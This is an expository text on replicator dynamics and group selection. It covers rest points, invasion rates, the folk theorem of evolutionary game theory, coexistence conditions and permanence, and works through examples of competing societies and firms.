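# Replicator dynamics and selection between groups: when types coexist, when coexistence is stable, and which other dynamics have the same equilibria

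## What does the replicator equation say about the shares of competing groups?

The replicator equation is a differential equation for populations whose members copy themselves at different rates. A *type*, in this theory, is any kind of unit that makes faithful copies of itself. It can be a gene or a way of behaving, and it can also be a kind of group, such as a society, a firm or an institution. The *share* of a type is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. Types that grow faster than average gain share and types that grow more slowly lose it. With $x_i$ for the share of type $i$, $f_i$ for its growth rate and $\bar f$ for the average growth rate, the equation reads

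$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced the replicator equation to fill a gap in the theory of animal conflict. Five years earlier, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price had defined what makes a mix of behaviours stable, but they had given no rule for how the mix changes when something disturbs it. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation in 1983, borrowing Richard Dawkins's word "replicator" for anything that gives rise to copies of itself and comes in variants that affect how many copies there are. By then, according to Sigmund (1984) in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, researchers in population genetics, ecology, animal behaviour and the chemistry of early life had independently arrived at the same dynamics. Sigmund adds that the replicators can be genes, individuals,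 groups or species, depending on where selection acts most decisively.

### From numbers to shares

Let $N_i$ be the number of units of type $i$. For societies one can count either the societies of each kind or the people who live in them, as long as the choice stays the same throughout. The *fitness* $f_i$ of a type is its growth rate per unit, so that

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = f_i N_i .$$

The whole population is $N = N_1 + \dots + N_n$, and the shares are $x_i = N_i/N$. The *mean fitness* is the average of the fitnesses, each weighted by the share of its type: $\bar f = x_1 f_1 + \dots + x_n f_n$. Adding up the growth of all the types shows that the population as a whole grows at exactly this rate, $dN/dt = \bar f N$. The quotient rule then does the rest:

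$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{N}\frac{dN_i}{dt} - \frac{N_i}{N^2}\frac{dN}{dt} = f_i x_i - x_i \bar f = x_i(f_i - \bar f).$$

This is the derivation that Taylor and Jonker give, and it uses nothing beyond the definition of a growth rate.

The list of all shares at one moment, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, is the *population state*. Since shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1, the possible states form a geometric figure called the *simplex*, which is a line segment for two types and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle represents a population with a single type, each edge represents populations missing one type, and the interior represents populations with all three. Under the replicator equation, the population state always stays in the simplex, because the changes in the shares sum to zero.

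Changes in the groups' shares depend only on differences in fitness. If a plague or a run of good harvests changes every group's growth rate by the same amount, the mean changes by that amount too, and the shares are unaffected. The biochemist Manfred Eigen's work on self-copying molecules provides a physical example. The molecules multiply in a stirred reactor, and an outflow holds their total concentration constant. The outflow rate must therefore equal the mean fitness, and a molecule's share grows only if it copies itself faster than the outflow removes it.

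For calculations it is often easier to follow the ratio of two shares. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, derives the rule

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{x_i}{x_j}\right) = \frac{x_i}{x_j}\,(f_i - f_j),$$

in which the mean has dropped out. The ratio of any two types grows at the difference of their fitnesses, whatever the other types are doing at the time.

### Constant fitness

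Take two kinds of society, one growing at 3% a year and the other at 2%, and let the faster kind start with 10% of the population. The ratio of faster to slower is then 1 to 9, and it grows at 1% a year. The two kinds are level when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 9}{0.01} \approx 220 \text{ years}.$$

(If growth compounds once a year instead of continuously, the answer is 225 years.) The faster kind takes another 220 years to go from 50% to 90%. Its share follows an S-shaped curve over time. The share grows by 0.09 percentage points a year when it is at 10% and by 0.25 when it is at 50%. Near 100% it grows slowly again because the slower kind's share is already small.

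The slower society never shrinks. Over the first 220 years it grows 81-fold, but the faster one grows 729-fold, so the slower society's share of the world falls from 90% to 50%. Someone living in the slower society would see steady growth and could easily miss this decline. The replicator equation contains no information about absolute size, so a type whose share is falling toward zero may still be growing.

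Fitness in this example is *constant*, meaning each type has a fixed growth rate regardless of which other types are present. The ratio rule then gives $x_i/x_j$ at time $t$ as its starting value times $e^{(f_i - f_j)t}$. Unless $f_i = f_j$, this goes either to zero or to infinity, so all types can coexist permanently only if their fitnesses are exactly equal. If several types tie for the highest fitness, they survive in their starting proportions relative to one another and the rest vanish. Eigen ran into this result when asking how early life could have stored much information. If molecules copy themselves independently at constant rates, then barring an exact tie, only one molecular species survives and the information encoded in the others is lost.

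A small difference in fitness slows the change in shares but does not alter the final outcome. If the two societies grew at 2.1% and 2% a year, the faster-growing one's share would take about 2,200 years to rise from 10% to 50%, instead of 220. So a historian who finds two kinds of society side by side after several centuries cannot conclude from that alone that they are in equilibrium.

### Fitness that depends on the shares

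Fixed growth rates are very unlikely to be exactly equal. Lasting coexistence becomes plausible when fitness is *frequency-dependent*, meaning that $f_i$ is a function $f_i(x)$ of the population state. Changes in the groups' shares can then make their growth rates equal.

Suppose the faster kind of society owes its lead to a trade that pays less the more societies take part in it, so that its growth rate is 3% minus two percentage points times its share, while the other kind still grows at 2%. For two types the replicator equation simplifies to $dx/dt = x(1-x)(f_1 - f_2)$, with $x$ the share of the first type, and here it becomes

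$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(0.01 - 0.02x).$$

The traders have no fitness lead at a share of 50%. Starting from 10%, they need about 520 years to reach 45%, compared with 200 years under constant fitness, and their share then approaches 50% without passing it. If they started at 80%, their share would fall towards 50%.

The classic example in biology is Maynard Smith and Price's Hawk–Dove game. Two animals compete for a resource worth $G$. A Hawk fights until one side is injured, which lowers the injured animal's payoff by $C$, where $C > G$. A Dove flees as soon as its opponent escalates. Two Hawks expect $(G-C)/2$ each, two Doves expect $G/2$ each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove gets $G$. If a fraction $x$ of the population are Hawks and encounters are random, a Hawk's expected payoff exceeds a Dove's by $(G - Cx)/2$. Hawks do well when they are rare because they mostly meet Doves, but once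 their share passes $G/C$, they injure one another often enough that Doves do better. Sigmund concludes that more severe injuries lead to fewer Hawks.

If types meet at random and $a_{ij}$ is the payoff to type $i$ from an encounter with type $j$, the fitness of type $i$ is $f_i(x) = a_{i1}x_1 + \dots + a_{in}x_n$, which is linear in the shares. Much of the theory concerns this linear case, though the replicator equation also allows nonlinear fitness.

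Frequency dependence does not guarantee coexistence. If a type's fitness rises with its own share, as the value of a technical standard rises with the number of people who use it, whichever type starts far enough ahead drives out the other. The shape of the functions $f_i(x)$ determines which population states are equilibria and which of those are stable.

### The same equation from imitation

The derivation from growing numbers suits bacteria better than societies, which seldom have offspring and instead copy one another. A government adopts a neighbour's legal code, for example, or a firm copies a rival's way of organising its factories. Taylor and Jonker already allowed for this, writing that a successful strategy can spread because individuals switch to it or because offspring inherit it.

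Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, works out the imitation version step by step, using a rule that Dirk Helbing and Karl Schlag proposed in the 1990s. The population has a fixed size. From time to time, a member gets the chance to reconsider its type, picks another member at random and compares their payoffs. It switches to the other's type only if the other earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference.

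Consider the traffic between types $i$ and $j$. A meeting in which a member of $j$ looks at a member of $i$ happens at a rate proportional to $x_j x_i$, and so does the reverse. When $f_i$ is larger than $f_j$, members move only from $j$ to $i$, at the rate $x_i x_j (f_i - f_j)$. When $f_i$ is smaller, they move only the other way, and the same expression, now negative, gives the loss to type $i$. Summing over all the types $j$ yields

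$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i \sum_j x_j (f_i - f_j) = x_i (f_i - \bar f),$$

because the shares $x_j$ add up to 1. It is the same equation, although nobody has been born and nobody has died. Payoff has taken the place of the growth rate, up to a constant factor for how often members reconsider, and that factor changes only the speed.

Members who follow this rule need to know only their own payoff and that of one other member. No one has to calculate the average payoff that appears in the equation. Sandholm shows that two other rules also produce the replicator equation. In one, members look only at their own payoff, and the lower it is, the more likely they are to copy another member chosen at random. In the other, they look only at the payoff of the member they have met, and the higher it is, the more likely they are to copy that member. Sandholm concludes that in the social sciences the replicator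 equation is best understood as the aggregate result of imitation.

This makes the equation usable for societies, but the derivation depends on the chance of switching being linear in payoff, as it is in all three rules. If members instead copied anyone better off with the same fixed probability, however large the gap, types with higher payoffs would still grow faster than those with lower payoffs, but their growth rates would differ from those in the replicator equation. There is little reason to think that governments or firms imitate in an exactly linear way, so it matters which conclusions also hold under other rules.

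### What the equation assumes

A type's share can change smoothly only if the population is very large. In a population of 50 firms, it can change only in steps of 2 percentage points, and many of those changes are due to chance. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, therefore assume an infinite population or treat the shares as expected values. Sandholm justifies the smooth approximation with a theorem that Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970. For any fixed time span and margin of error, the actual shares in a large enough population will almost certainly stay within that margin of the equation's solution for the whole span. The theorem does not extend to an unlimited future. Under pure imitation in a finite population, the last member of a rare type may happen to switch, and then the type is gone. There are only about two hundred sovereign states today, so for them the replicator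 equation describes tendencies at best.

The equation also assumes faithful copying. Taylor and Jonker assume that every individual keeps one strategy for life and that its offspring use the same one. Sigmund's survey notes that the equation therefore excludes mutation and genetic recombination. It also excludes cases where a society copies a constitution but ends up with something different.

The equation also has no term for invention, so new types cannot appear. The factor $x_i$ on the right-hand side means that a share of zero stays at zero, however well the missing type would have done. Imitation has the same limit, because people cannot copy a behavior that nobody practices.

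A fourth assumption is easier to overlook. When fitness is a function of the shares alone, the total size of the population has no influence on who wins. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, examine what happens when it does. They begin with the standard equations of ecology, in which each type has an intrinsic growth rate $r_i$ of its own and the effects of other types depend on their absolute numbers. For two types the quotient rule gives

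$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = N x_1 x_2 \left[\frac{r_1 - r_2}{N} + f_1 - f_2\right],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ now stand only for the payoffs from interaction. If the intrinsic rates are equal, or if the population grows without limit, the first term disappears and the replicator equation remains. If the rates differ and the population is bounded, the shares depend on $N$, and no equation in the shares alone exists.

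This difference can change which types survive. In one of their examples, defectors do better than cooperators in every encounter, and with equal intrinsic rates the cooperators die out. If the cooperators' intrinsic rate is raised from 1 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, both types survive. The quotient rule still holds at every moment if $f_i$ means the whole growth rate, but that growth rate is no longer a function of the shares alone. Assuming that it depends only on the shares needs an argument when societies compete for a limited amount of land.

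### Three processes called group selection

Everything so far applies to groups if the types are kinds of group, such as kinds of firm or society. Each kind then has a growth rate, its copies resemble it, and $x_i$ is the share of groups of kind $i$. What happens among a group's members may determine $f_i$, but it does not change the group's kind. This is the plainest of the three meanings of selection between groups, and the only one in which the equation holds unchanged with groups as its units.

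Often, though, the members of a group compete with one another while the groups compete too. Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, models many groups of cooperators and defectors. Inside each group, individuals with higher payoffs multiply at the expense of the others. At the same time whole groups copy themselves, faster if their members' average payoff is higher, and each copy replaces a randomly chosen group. If $x_i$ is now the share of groups with $i$ cooperators and $G_i$ the average payoff in such a group, competition between groups contributes the term

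$$\lambda\, x_i\,(G_i - \bar G),$$

which is the replicator equation again, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ for the strength of selection between groups relative to selection inside them. Cooney calls this part the "group-level replicator dynamics". A second term describes how competition among the members shifts groups from one composition to another, and so a group does not stay true to its type. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) presents the two terms together as the multilevel analogue of the replicator equation.

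The distinction between constant and frequency-dependent fitness also applies to groups. In Cooney's model, $G_i$ depends only on the group's own composition, so each kind of group has a constant fitness even though the individuals inside it do not. Most work in this line uses the same assumption. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) instead models pairwise contests between groups, so a group's success depends on which other groups are present.

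In the remaining process, groups are temporary. Individuals form groups, earn payoffs that depend on who else is in their group, and then disperse into the wider population, from which new groups form. An early example is Maynard Smith's haystack model of the 1960s, in which mice breed for a while in separate haystacks and then mix. Since no group leaves descendants, the types in the replicator equation are kinds of individual, and each type's fitness is averaged over the groups its members may join.

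*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies of group selection, describes a related distinction long used in the field. "Multilevel selection I" tracks the frequency of individual traits and treats groups as settings that affect individuals' fitness. "Multilevel selection II" tracks the frequency of the groups themselves, which must then differ in how well they persist or reproduce. Models of groups that dissolve and re-form belong to the first category, and models that treat whole groups as types belong to the second. Cooney's model has features of both, and some theorists doubt that the categories always describe separate processes. Definitions also vary among undergraduate biology textbooks. A review of them, *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, found that most define the subject as the differential survival and spread of groups, while several define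 it as selection at more than one level at once. A claim that group selection preserves variety can therefore mean that different kinds of firm survive side by side or that cooperators survive within firms, and either can be true without the other.

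## Which population states are at rest, and which of them can last?

A population is at rest when no type's share is changing. Under the replicator equation, the share of type $i$ changes at the rate $x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, which is zero only if the type is absent or its fitness equals the mean. So at a rest point all the types present are equally fit. Conversely, if all the types present are equally fit, the mean equals their common fitness and no share changes.

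A population with only one type is always at rest, whatever the payoffs, because that type's fitness is the mean fitness. If every society were a monarchy, the share of monarchies would stay at 100% even if a republic would outgrow them, because no republics would exist. With $n$ types there are at least $n$ rest points, one at each corner of the simplex. There may be others where several types coexist with equal fitness. When fitness is linear in the shares, these points are solutions of linear equations, and Hofbauer and Sigmund note that, barring coincidences, there is at most one solution for each combination of types. Three types thus allow up to seven rest points: the three corners, one on each edge of the triangle and one inside.

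At a rest point, only the types' shares of the population have to stay constant. The population may still be growing and, as Sandholm points out, its members may still be changing type. For example, dissatisfied members who copy others at random keep switching, but as many switch into each type as out of it.

### Interior and boundary rest points

A rest point with every type present is an *interior equilibrium*. A rest point with at least one type missing is a *boundary rest point*, and the population may stay there only because the type that would move it away is absent.

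A stricter condition than being at rest is being a *Nash equilibrium*, a population state in which no type, present or absent, would earn more than the types present. That is, whenever $x_i > 0$, $f_i(x) \ge f_j(x)$ for every type $j$. An interior equilibrium always satisfies this, since every type is present and all earn the same. At a boundary rest point, the inequality holds among the types present but may fail for an absent one. Sandholm calls such a state a *restricted equilibrium*, meaning that it is a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game without the absent types. For example, the all-monarchy world is an equilibrium of the game in which monarchy is the only form of government.

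### The invasion test

To check an absent type, add a little of it and see whether it spreads. Let $z$ be a boundary rest point and let type $i$ appear with a tiny share. While the population is still close to $z$, fitnesses are close to their values at $z$, so the newcomer's share grows or shrinks roughly exponentially,

$$x_i(t) \approx x_i(0)\, e^{s_i t}, \qquad s_i = f_i(z) - \bar f(z).$$

The number $s_i$ is the type's *invasion rate* at $z$. The newcomer spreads if this rate is positive and dies out if it is negative. A boundary rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no absent type has a positive invasion rate.

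Mathematicians call $s_i$ a *transversal eigenvalue*. Near a rest point, the eigenvalues of the replicator equation's linear approximation are the growth rates of small disturbances. Differentiating $x_i(f_i - \bar f)$ at $x_i = 0$ leaves only one nonzero term, $f_i - \bar f$, which multiplies the newcomer's own share, so $f_i - \bar f$ is an eigenvalue. It is called transversal because the corresponding disturbance leads away from the boundary face where type $i$ is missing.

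Ecologists use the same quantity to ask whether a species can return after becoming rare. Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022), in *Permanence via invasion graphs*, define it for communities that fluctuate as well, by averaging the newcomer's growth rate over time. They prove that the average is zero for every species already present. (A resident that grew on average would increase without limit, and one that shrank on average would disappear.)

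When a newcomer's invasion rate is exactly zero, the state still counts as a Nash equilibrium, but the linear approximation no longer shows whether the newcomer spreads, so one has to look at what happens as its share increases.

### Raiders and traders

Suppose the players in the Hawk–Dove game from the previous section are groups. When two groups meet, raiders fight for the prize, while traders share it with other traders but give way to raiders. The prize is worth $G = 2$, and losing a fight lowers a group's payoff by $C = 6$. The expected payoffs are as follows.

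| Payoff to | from meeting raiders | from meeting traders |
|---|---|---|
| Raiders | −2 | 2 |
| Traders | 0 | 1 |

Let one unit of payoff be worth one percentage point of growth a year, on top of a growth rate common to all groups. If $x$ is the raiders' share and groups meet at random, raiders have fitness $-2x + 2(1-x) = 2 - 4x$ and traders have fitness $1 - x$. The difference is $1 - 3x$. With time measured in centuries (one percentage point a year is one unit per century), the replicator equation becomes

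$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(1-3x).$$

There are three rest points: all traders ($x=0$), all raiders ($x=1$) and a mixture with one third raiders.

Neither pure population passes the invasion test. A raider among traders earns 2 while the traders earn 1, so its invasion rate is $+1$. A trader among raiders earns 0 while the raiders lose 2 each in their fights, so its invasion rate is $+2$. At $x = 1/3$ both types earn $2/3$ and neither is absent, so the mixture is a Nash equilibrium. The raiders' payoff minus the traders' is $1-3x$, which is positive below one third and negative above it, so the population moves towards the mixture from either side. One third is $G/C$, the share at which Hawks lose their advantage over Doves. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, notes that a population of pure fighters can also be invaded by mutants that fight, but less often.

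A state can pass the invasion test and still be worse for its groups than another state. Everyone earns 1 in the all-trader population but only $2/3$ in the mixture. Mean fitness is $1 - 3x^2$, so it falls as the raiders' share $x$ rises from zero to one third. The all-trader population cannot last because each new raider gains from entering it, while the loss falls mostly on others.

For two types with linear payoffs, the two invasion rates determine everything. Write $s_1$ for the rate at which type 1 invades a pure population of type 2, and $s_2$ for the reverse. The fitness difference is then

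$$f_1 - f_2 = s_1(1-x) - s_2 x.$$

If both rates are positive, the types coexist at $x = s_1/(s_1+s_2)$, which for raiders and traders is $1/(1+2) = 1/3$. If both are negative, neither type can invade the other, and which one takes over depends on the starting shares. If one is positive and the other negative, the type with the positive rate takes over whatever the starting shares.

Ecologists call the case of two positive rates mutual invasibility, and Hofbauer and Schreiber trace its use as a criterion for coexistence back to work of the 1960s and 1970s. The criterion can mislead when there are more than two types, because a newcomer that can invade each type separately may fail against a mixture of them. Suppose a third kind of group, herders, earns $-1.5$ from meeting raiders and $1.5$ from meeting traders. Herders can invade an all-raider population, where raiders earn $-2$, and an all-trader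 population, where traders earn 1. But in the mixture of one-third raiders and two-thirds traders, herders average $\tfrac13(-1.5) + \tfrac23(1.5) = 0.5$ while raiders and traders average $2/3$, so herders die out.

*Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (Le, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of games in which this happens systematically. Each type has its own invasion rate, which is the same whichever other type it invades. If all the rates are positive, no single-type state is stable, yet many types may still be lost. When payoffs are scaled so that a type earns zero against itself, the survivors are the types whose invasion rate exceeds the mean fitness of the final mixture. On this scale the mean for raiders and traders is $2/3$, so a third type can invade with a rate of 0.8 but not with a rate of 0.5.

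### The folk theorem

The *folk theorem of evolutionary game theory* connects Nash equilibria to the long-run behaviour of the replicator equation. A rest point is *stable* if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, and *asymptotically stable* if the population also returns to it. Hofbauer and Sigmund state four results.

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. The types present all earn the highest payoff on offer, so they earn the same.

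2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable. *Strict* means that any other type or mix of types would do worse against the population. Only a single-type state can be strict, because in a mixed equilibrium each ingredient does as well as the whole mix. If type $i$ is strictly best when everyone is of type $i$, then by continuity it is still best when almost everyone is. Near that corner the ratio $x_j/x_i$ shrinks exponentially for every other type $j$.

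3. If a population starts with all types present and converges to a rest point, that rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose it were not. Some type that vanishes in the limit would then have a positive invasion rate there. Once the population came close enough, this type's share would be growing, and it could not go to zero.

4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If some absent type has a positive invasion rate, then even the smallest amount of it grows exponentially until the population has moved a noticeable distance away.

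The last two results, which Sandholm credits to Immanuel Bomze and John Nachbar, imply that neither an all-raider nor an all-trader population can last.

None of the four statements is true in reverse. The all-trader state is at rest but is not a Nash equilibrium, and the mixture of raiders and traders is asymptotically stable but not strict. The Stag Hunt has a Nash equilibrium that is not stable. Anyone who hunts hare earns 1, and anyone who hunts stag earns 3 if the partner does the same and nothing otherwise. If $y$ is the share of stag hunters, the fitness difference is $3y - 1$, so the rest points are again 0, $1/3$ and 1, but the motion is exactly the reverse of that of the raiders. At $y = 1/3$ nobody can gain by switching, but one extra stag hunter makes stag the better choice for everyone and one fewer makes hare better, so the population moves away to all stag or all hare.

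A Nash equilibrium can even be a state that no population with all types present ever approaches. Suppose some groups sign a treaty that gives each signatory a payoff of 1 when two of them meet, and all other meetings give a payoff of 0. In a population without signatories, a single signatory would get 0 like everyone else, so its invasion rate is zero and the state is a Nash equilibrium. But once signatories have a positive share $y$, they sometimes meet one another. Their share then grows according to $dy/dt = y^2(1-y)$, so every population with both types present moves away from the equilibrium.

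There is always at least one Nash equilibrium to be found. Hofbauer and Sigmund prove this for linear payoffs by adding a trickle of immigration to the replicator equation, so that every type keeps arriving at a small rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f - n\varepsilon) + \varepsilon.$$

No type can now be absent, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees a rest point in the interior. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives $f_i - \bar f = n\varepsilon - \varepsilon/x_i$, so no type's fitness exceeds the mean by more than $n\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, some sequence of these rest points converges to a state where no type's fitness exceeds the mean, which is a Nash equilibrium. The trickle therefore removes the rest points that existed only because a type was absent.

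### Populations that never settle

The folk theorem restricts where a population can settle, but a population may never settle. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. If a loss lowers a type's payoff by more than a win raises it, the only Nash equilibrium is an interior mixture, and Hofbauer and Sigmund show that every other population with all three types spirals outwards. It passes near the all-rock state, then all-paper, then all-scissors, coming closer to the boundary on every round. None of these single-type states is a Nash equilibrium, which is consistent with the theorem because the population never converges to any of them. Each can be invaded, which seems to favour coexistence, but here the sizes of the invasion rates matter as well as their signs. Hofbauer and Schreiber prove that, under mild technical conditions, the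 signs are enough to determine whether the types coexist when no chain of successive invasions leads back to where it began.

Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, gives a more extreme example with seven strategies and a single Nash equilibrium, an equal mixture of the first three. This equilibrium passes every invasion test, yet the replicator equation eliminates all three of its strategies from almost every starting point. Strategies 1 to 3 form an outward-spiralling Rock–Paper–Scissors game, and so do strategies 5 to 7. As the first trio spirals outwards, the population spends long periods with almost everyone using strategy 3. Strategy 4 does very well against strategy 3 and invades, and strategies 5 to 7 do very well against strategy 4 and displace it. The population then cycles among strategies 5 to 7. Most of the time, one of them makes up most of the population and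 earns about 0, while strategies 1 to 3 would earn about $-0.3$.

Examples like these take some care to build, but they show that finding a game's only Nash equilibrium is not enough to predict which types will survive.

### How long a doomed state can last

If the missing type never appears, a rest point that fails the invasion test lasts forever. Even when the type does appear, the population may stay where it is for a long time. Near a rest point all the types present have almost the same fitness, and a newcomer's growth, though exponential, starts from a very small share. To grow from a share $p_0$ to a share $p$ that is still small, it needs roughly

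$$t \approx \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{p}{p_0},$$

where $s$ is its invasion rate. Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Long transients in ecology*, give the dependence on $s$ for unstable steady states in general: the time a system spends near one is inversely proportional to the growth rate of the fastest-growing disturbance.

Suppose one society in a thousand turns to raiding while all the others trade. By the replicator equation above, raiders need about 230 years to reach 1% and another 270 to reach 10%. For two centuries, the population of traders would look stable to anyone tracking the shares. If raiders started as one society in 100,000, they would take about 460 years longer to reach 1%. Halving the raiders' advantage would double all these times.

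The wait is longer still when the invasion rate is zero. Signatories of the treaty also gain up to one percentage point a year, but only from meeting one another, so they need about 90,000 years to grow from a thousandth of the population to a hundredth. The treaty would look like a failure on any historical timescale. In a finite population, chance would probably determine long before then whether signatories spread or die out.

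The same arithmetic explains why the outward spiral of Rock–Paper–Scissors slows down. While rock dominates, paper grows and scissors shrink. Scissors must then recover before they can displace paper, so each pause near a corner is longer than the last. In the example that Hofbauer and Sigmund plot, a loss has a payoff of −1 and a win has a payoff of 0.55, and each pause eventually lasts about $1/0.55 \approx 1.8$ times as long as the one before. After a dozen pauses, they are several hundred times as long as the early ones, and a population in the middle of one looks as if a single type has won.

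## When is there an equilibrium in which every type survives?

Two types with linear payoffs have an interior equilibrium exactly when their invasion rates, $s_1 = a_{12} - a_{22}$ and $s_2 = a_{21} - a_{11}$, have the same sign. If both rates are positive, the types coexist at fixed shares, as the raiders and traders do (*coexistence*). If both are negative, the population moves away from the interior equilibrium and only one type survives, as in the Stag Hunt (*bistability*). If the rates have opposite signs, one type dominates and there is no interior equilibrium (*dominance*).

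### Any number of types

For $n$ types, let $A$ be the table of payoffs $a_{ij}$ and $(Ax)_i$ the fitness of type $i$ when the shares are $x$. An interior equilibrium is a solution of

$$(Ax)_1 = (Ax)_2 = \dots = (Ax)_n, \qquad x_1 + \dots + x_n = 1,$$

in which every $x_i$ is positive. The first part contains $n-1$ independent equalities, so together with the last equation there are $n$ linear equations for $n$ unknown shares. Such a system normally has exactly one solution. If any share in that solution is negative or zero, there is no interior equilibrium.

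Barring a coincidence in the payoffs, types that interact in pairs have at most one mix in which all of them can persist at constant shares. The equilibrium equations are linear, so if two different mixes $x$ and $y$ both solve them, so does every point on the straight line through $x$ and $y$. This happens, for instance, when two types are the same institution under two names. Any division of their joint share between the names is then an equilibrium, but a slight change in the payoffs of one of them normally leaves a single solution or none. Sigmund cites a proof by Christopher Zeeman that arbitrarily small changes in payoffs can always remove such a line of equilibria, and that a payoff table without one still lacks one after any small enough change.

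### Three types in separate niches

Suppose three kinds of firm serve different customers, so that each kind competes mainly with its own. Type $i$ grows at $r_i$ percent a year when it is rare, and its growth falls as its own share rises:

$$f_i = r_i - c\,x_i, \qquad r = (5, 4, 3).$$

The number $c$ is the rate at which a type's payoff falls as its share of the population grows. The game still has linear payoffs, since type $i$ earns $r_i$ when it meets any other type and $r_i - c$ when it meets its own.

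Let $\varphi$ be the fitness that all three types have at an interior equilibrium. Then $x_i = (r_i - \varphi)/c$, and since the shares add up to 1,

$$\varphi = \frac{5 + 4 + 3 - c}{3} = 4 - \frac{c}{3}.$$

With $c = 6$, the common growth rate is 2%, and the shares are $3/6 = 1/2$, $2/6 = 1/3$ and $1/6$. The type that grows fastest when rare has the largest share, which slows its growth to the common rate.

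With $c = 2$ the formula gives $\varphi = 10/3$, which is higher than the third type's growth rate even when that type is rare. Its share would have to be $-1/6$, so there is no interior equilibrium. Without the third type, the common growth rate of the other two is $(5 + 4 - 2)/2 = 3.5$, and their shares are $1.5/2 = 3/4$ and $0.5/2 = 1/4$. The third type's invasion rate at this state is $3 - 3.5 = -0.5$ percentage points a year. If a few such firms appear, their share halves about every 140 years.

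All three types fit only if $\varphi$ is below 3, that is, if $c > 3$. For $n$ types the same calculation gives the condition

$$c > \sum_i (r_i - r_{\min}),$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest of the growth rates. If the growth rates are one point apart, two types need $c > 1$, three need $c > 3$ and ten need $c > 45$. Each additional type makes coexistence harder for the weakest. At $c = 0$ fitness is constant and only the fastest-growing type survives.

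Sigmund describes the general form of this model, in which each type's fitness is any decreasing function $g_i(x_i)$ of its own share. A type survives exactly when its fitness while rare, $g_i(0)$, exceeds a threshold $K$. All survivors have fitness $K$ at the equilibrium, and every population that starts with these types present settles there. In the example, $K$ is 2 when $c = 6$ and 3.5 when $c = 2$. Sigmund notes that in a variant where the total concentration of the competing types is fixed, more of them can coexist when that total is higher. If a firm's fitness falls with the number of firms of its kind rather than their share, then $c$ grows in proportion to the whole population, and a larger market can hold more kinds of firm.

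### What happens without an interior equilibrium

In the example with $c = 2$, one can show that the third type dies out from every starting point, and not only when it starts out rare. The average fitness of the first two types is

$$\tfrac12(5 - 2x_1) + \tfrac12(4 - 2x_2) = 4.5 - (x_1 + x_2) = 3.5 + x_3,$$

while the third type's fitness is $3 - 2x_3$. The gap is $0.5 + 3x_3$, which is at least 0.5 whatever the shares. By the ratio rule for the replicator equation, the quantity $\sqrt{x_1x_2}/x_3$ grows at a rate equal to this gap, so it increases without limit. Its numerator can never exceed $1/2$, so $x_3$ must go to zero.

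The argument compares the third type with a mixture of the other two. A mixture is sometimes necessary because neither of the two alone is fitter than the third type in every state. With $c = 2.5$, for example, the third type is fitter than the first when the first is very common, and fitter than the second when the second is very common. But an equal mixture of the first two is fitter than the third type in every state, by at least 0.25.

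Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that, with linear payoffs, there is no interior equilibrium exactly when one mixture of types earns more than another against every population in which all types are present. As in the example, a weighted product of the shares then keeps increasing, so every path approaches the boundary of the simplex. This result is known as the *exclusion principle*.

A population can approach the boundary without any particular type disappearing. Sigmund cites an example by Akin and Josef Hofbauer with four types and no interior equilibrium, in which the population repeatedly comes close to each of the four corners in turn. Each type recovers every time its share becomes tiny. In a finite population, though, chance would probably eliminate a type while its share was that small.

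### Permanence

*Permanence* is a more direct criterion for survival than an interior equilibrium, which does not rule out extinction, as bistability and the outward spiral in Rock–Paper–Scissors show. The replicator equation is permanent if there is some minimum share $\delta > 0$, the same for all starting points, such that whenever all types are present at the start, every share eventually stays above $\delta$. The shares may then fluctuate forever, but small, rare shocks cannot wipe out a type.

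Hofbauer and Sigmund give a sufficient condition for linear payoffs. The equation is permanent if there are positive weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ such that

$$\sum_i p_i\,\bigl(f_i(b) - \bar f(b)\bigr) > 0$$

at every boundary rest point $b$. The types present at $b$ contribute nothing to this sum because their fitness equals the mean, which leaves a weighted sum of the missing types' invasion rates. Some of these rates may be negative, provided that the positive ones outweigh them under one set of weights for all the boundary rest points. The product $x_1^{p_1} \cdots x_n^{p_n}$, which is zero on the boundary and positive inside, explains why this works. Its growth rate is the weighted sum above, evaluated at the current state. A path that stays near the boundary for long spends most of its time close to rest points there, or has time averages that behave as if it did, so the product grows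 on average and the path has to move back inside.

The niche example with $c = 6$ has six boundary rest points, three with one type and three with two. The missing types' invasion rates at these points range from 1.5 to 8, so any positive weights satisfy the condition. With $c = 2$, the condition fails at the mix of the first two types because the third type's invasion rate there is negative.

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, let a win have payoff $w$, a loss $-l$ and a tie $0$. The only boundary rest points are the three corners. In an all-rock population, paper invades at rate $w$ and scissors decline at rate $l$. With equal weights, the condition for all three types to persist is therefore $w > l$, and by symmetry it is the same at the other corners. The outward spiral in the previous section had $w = 0.55$ and $l = 1$, which does not meet this condition.

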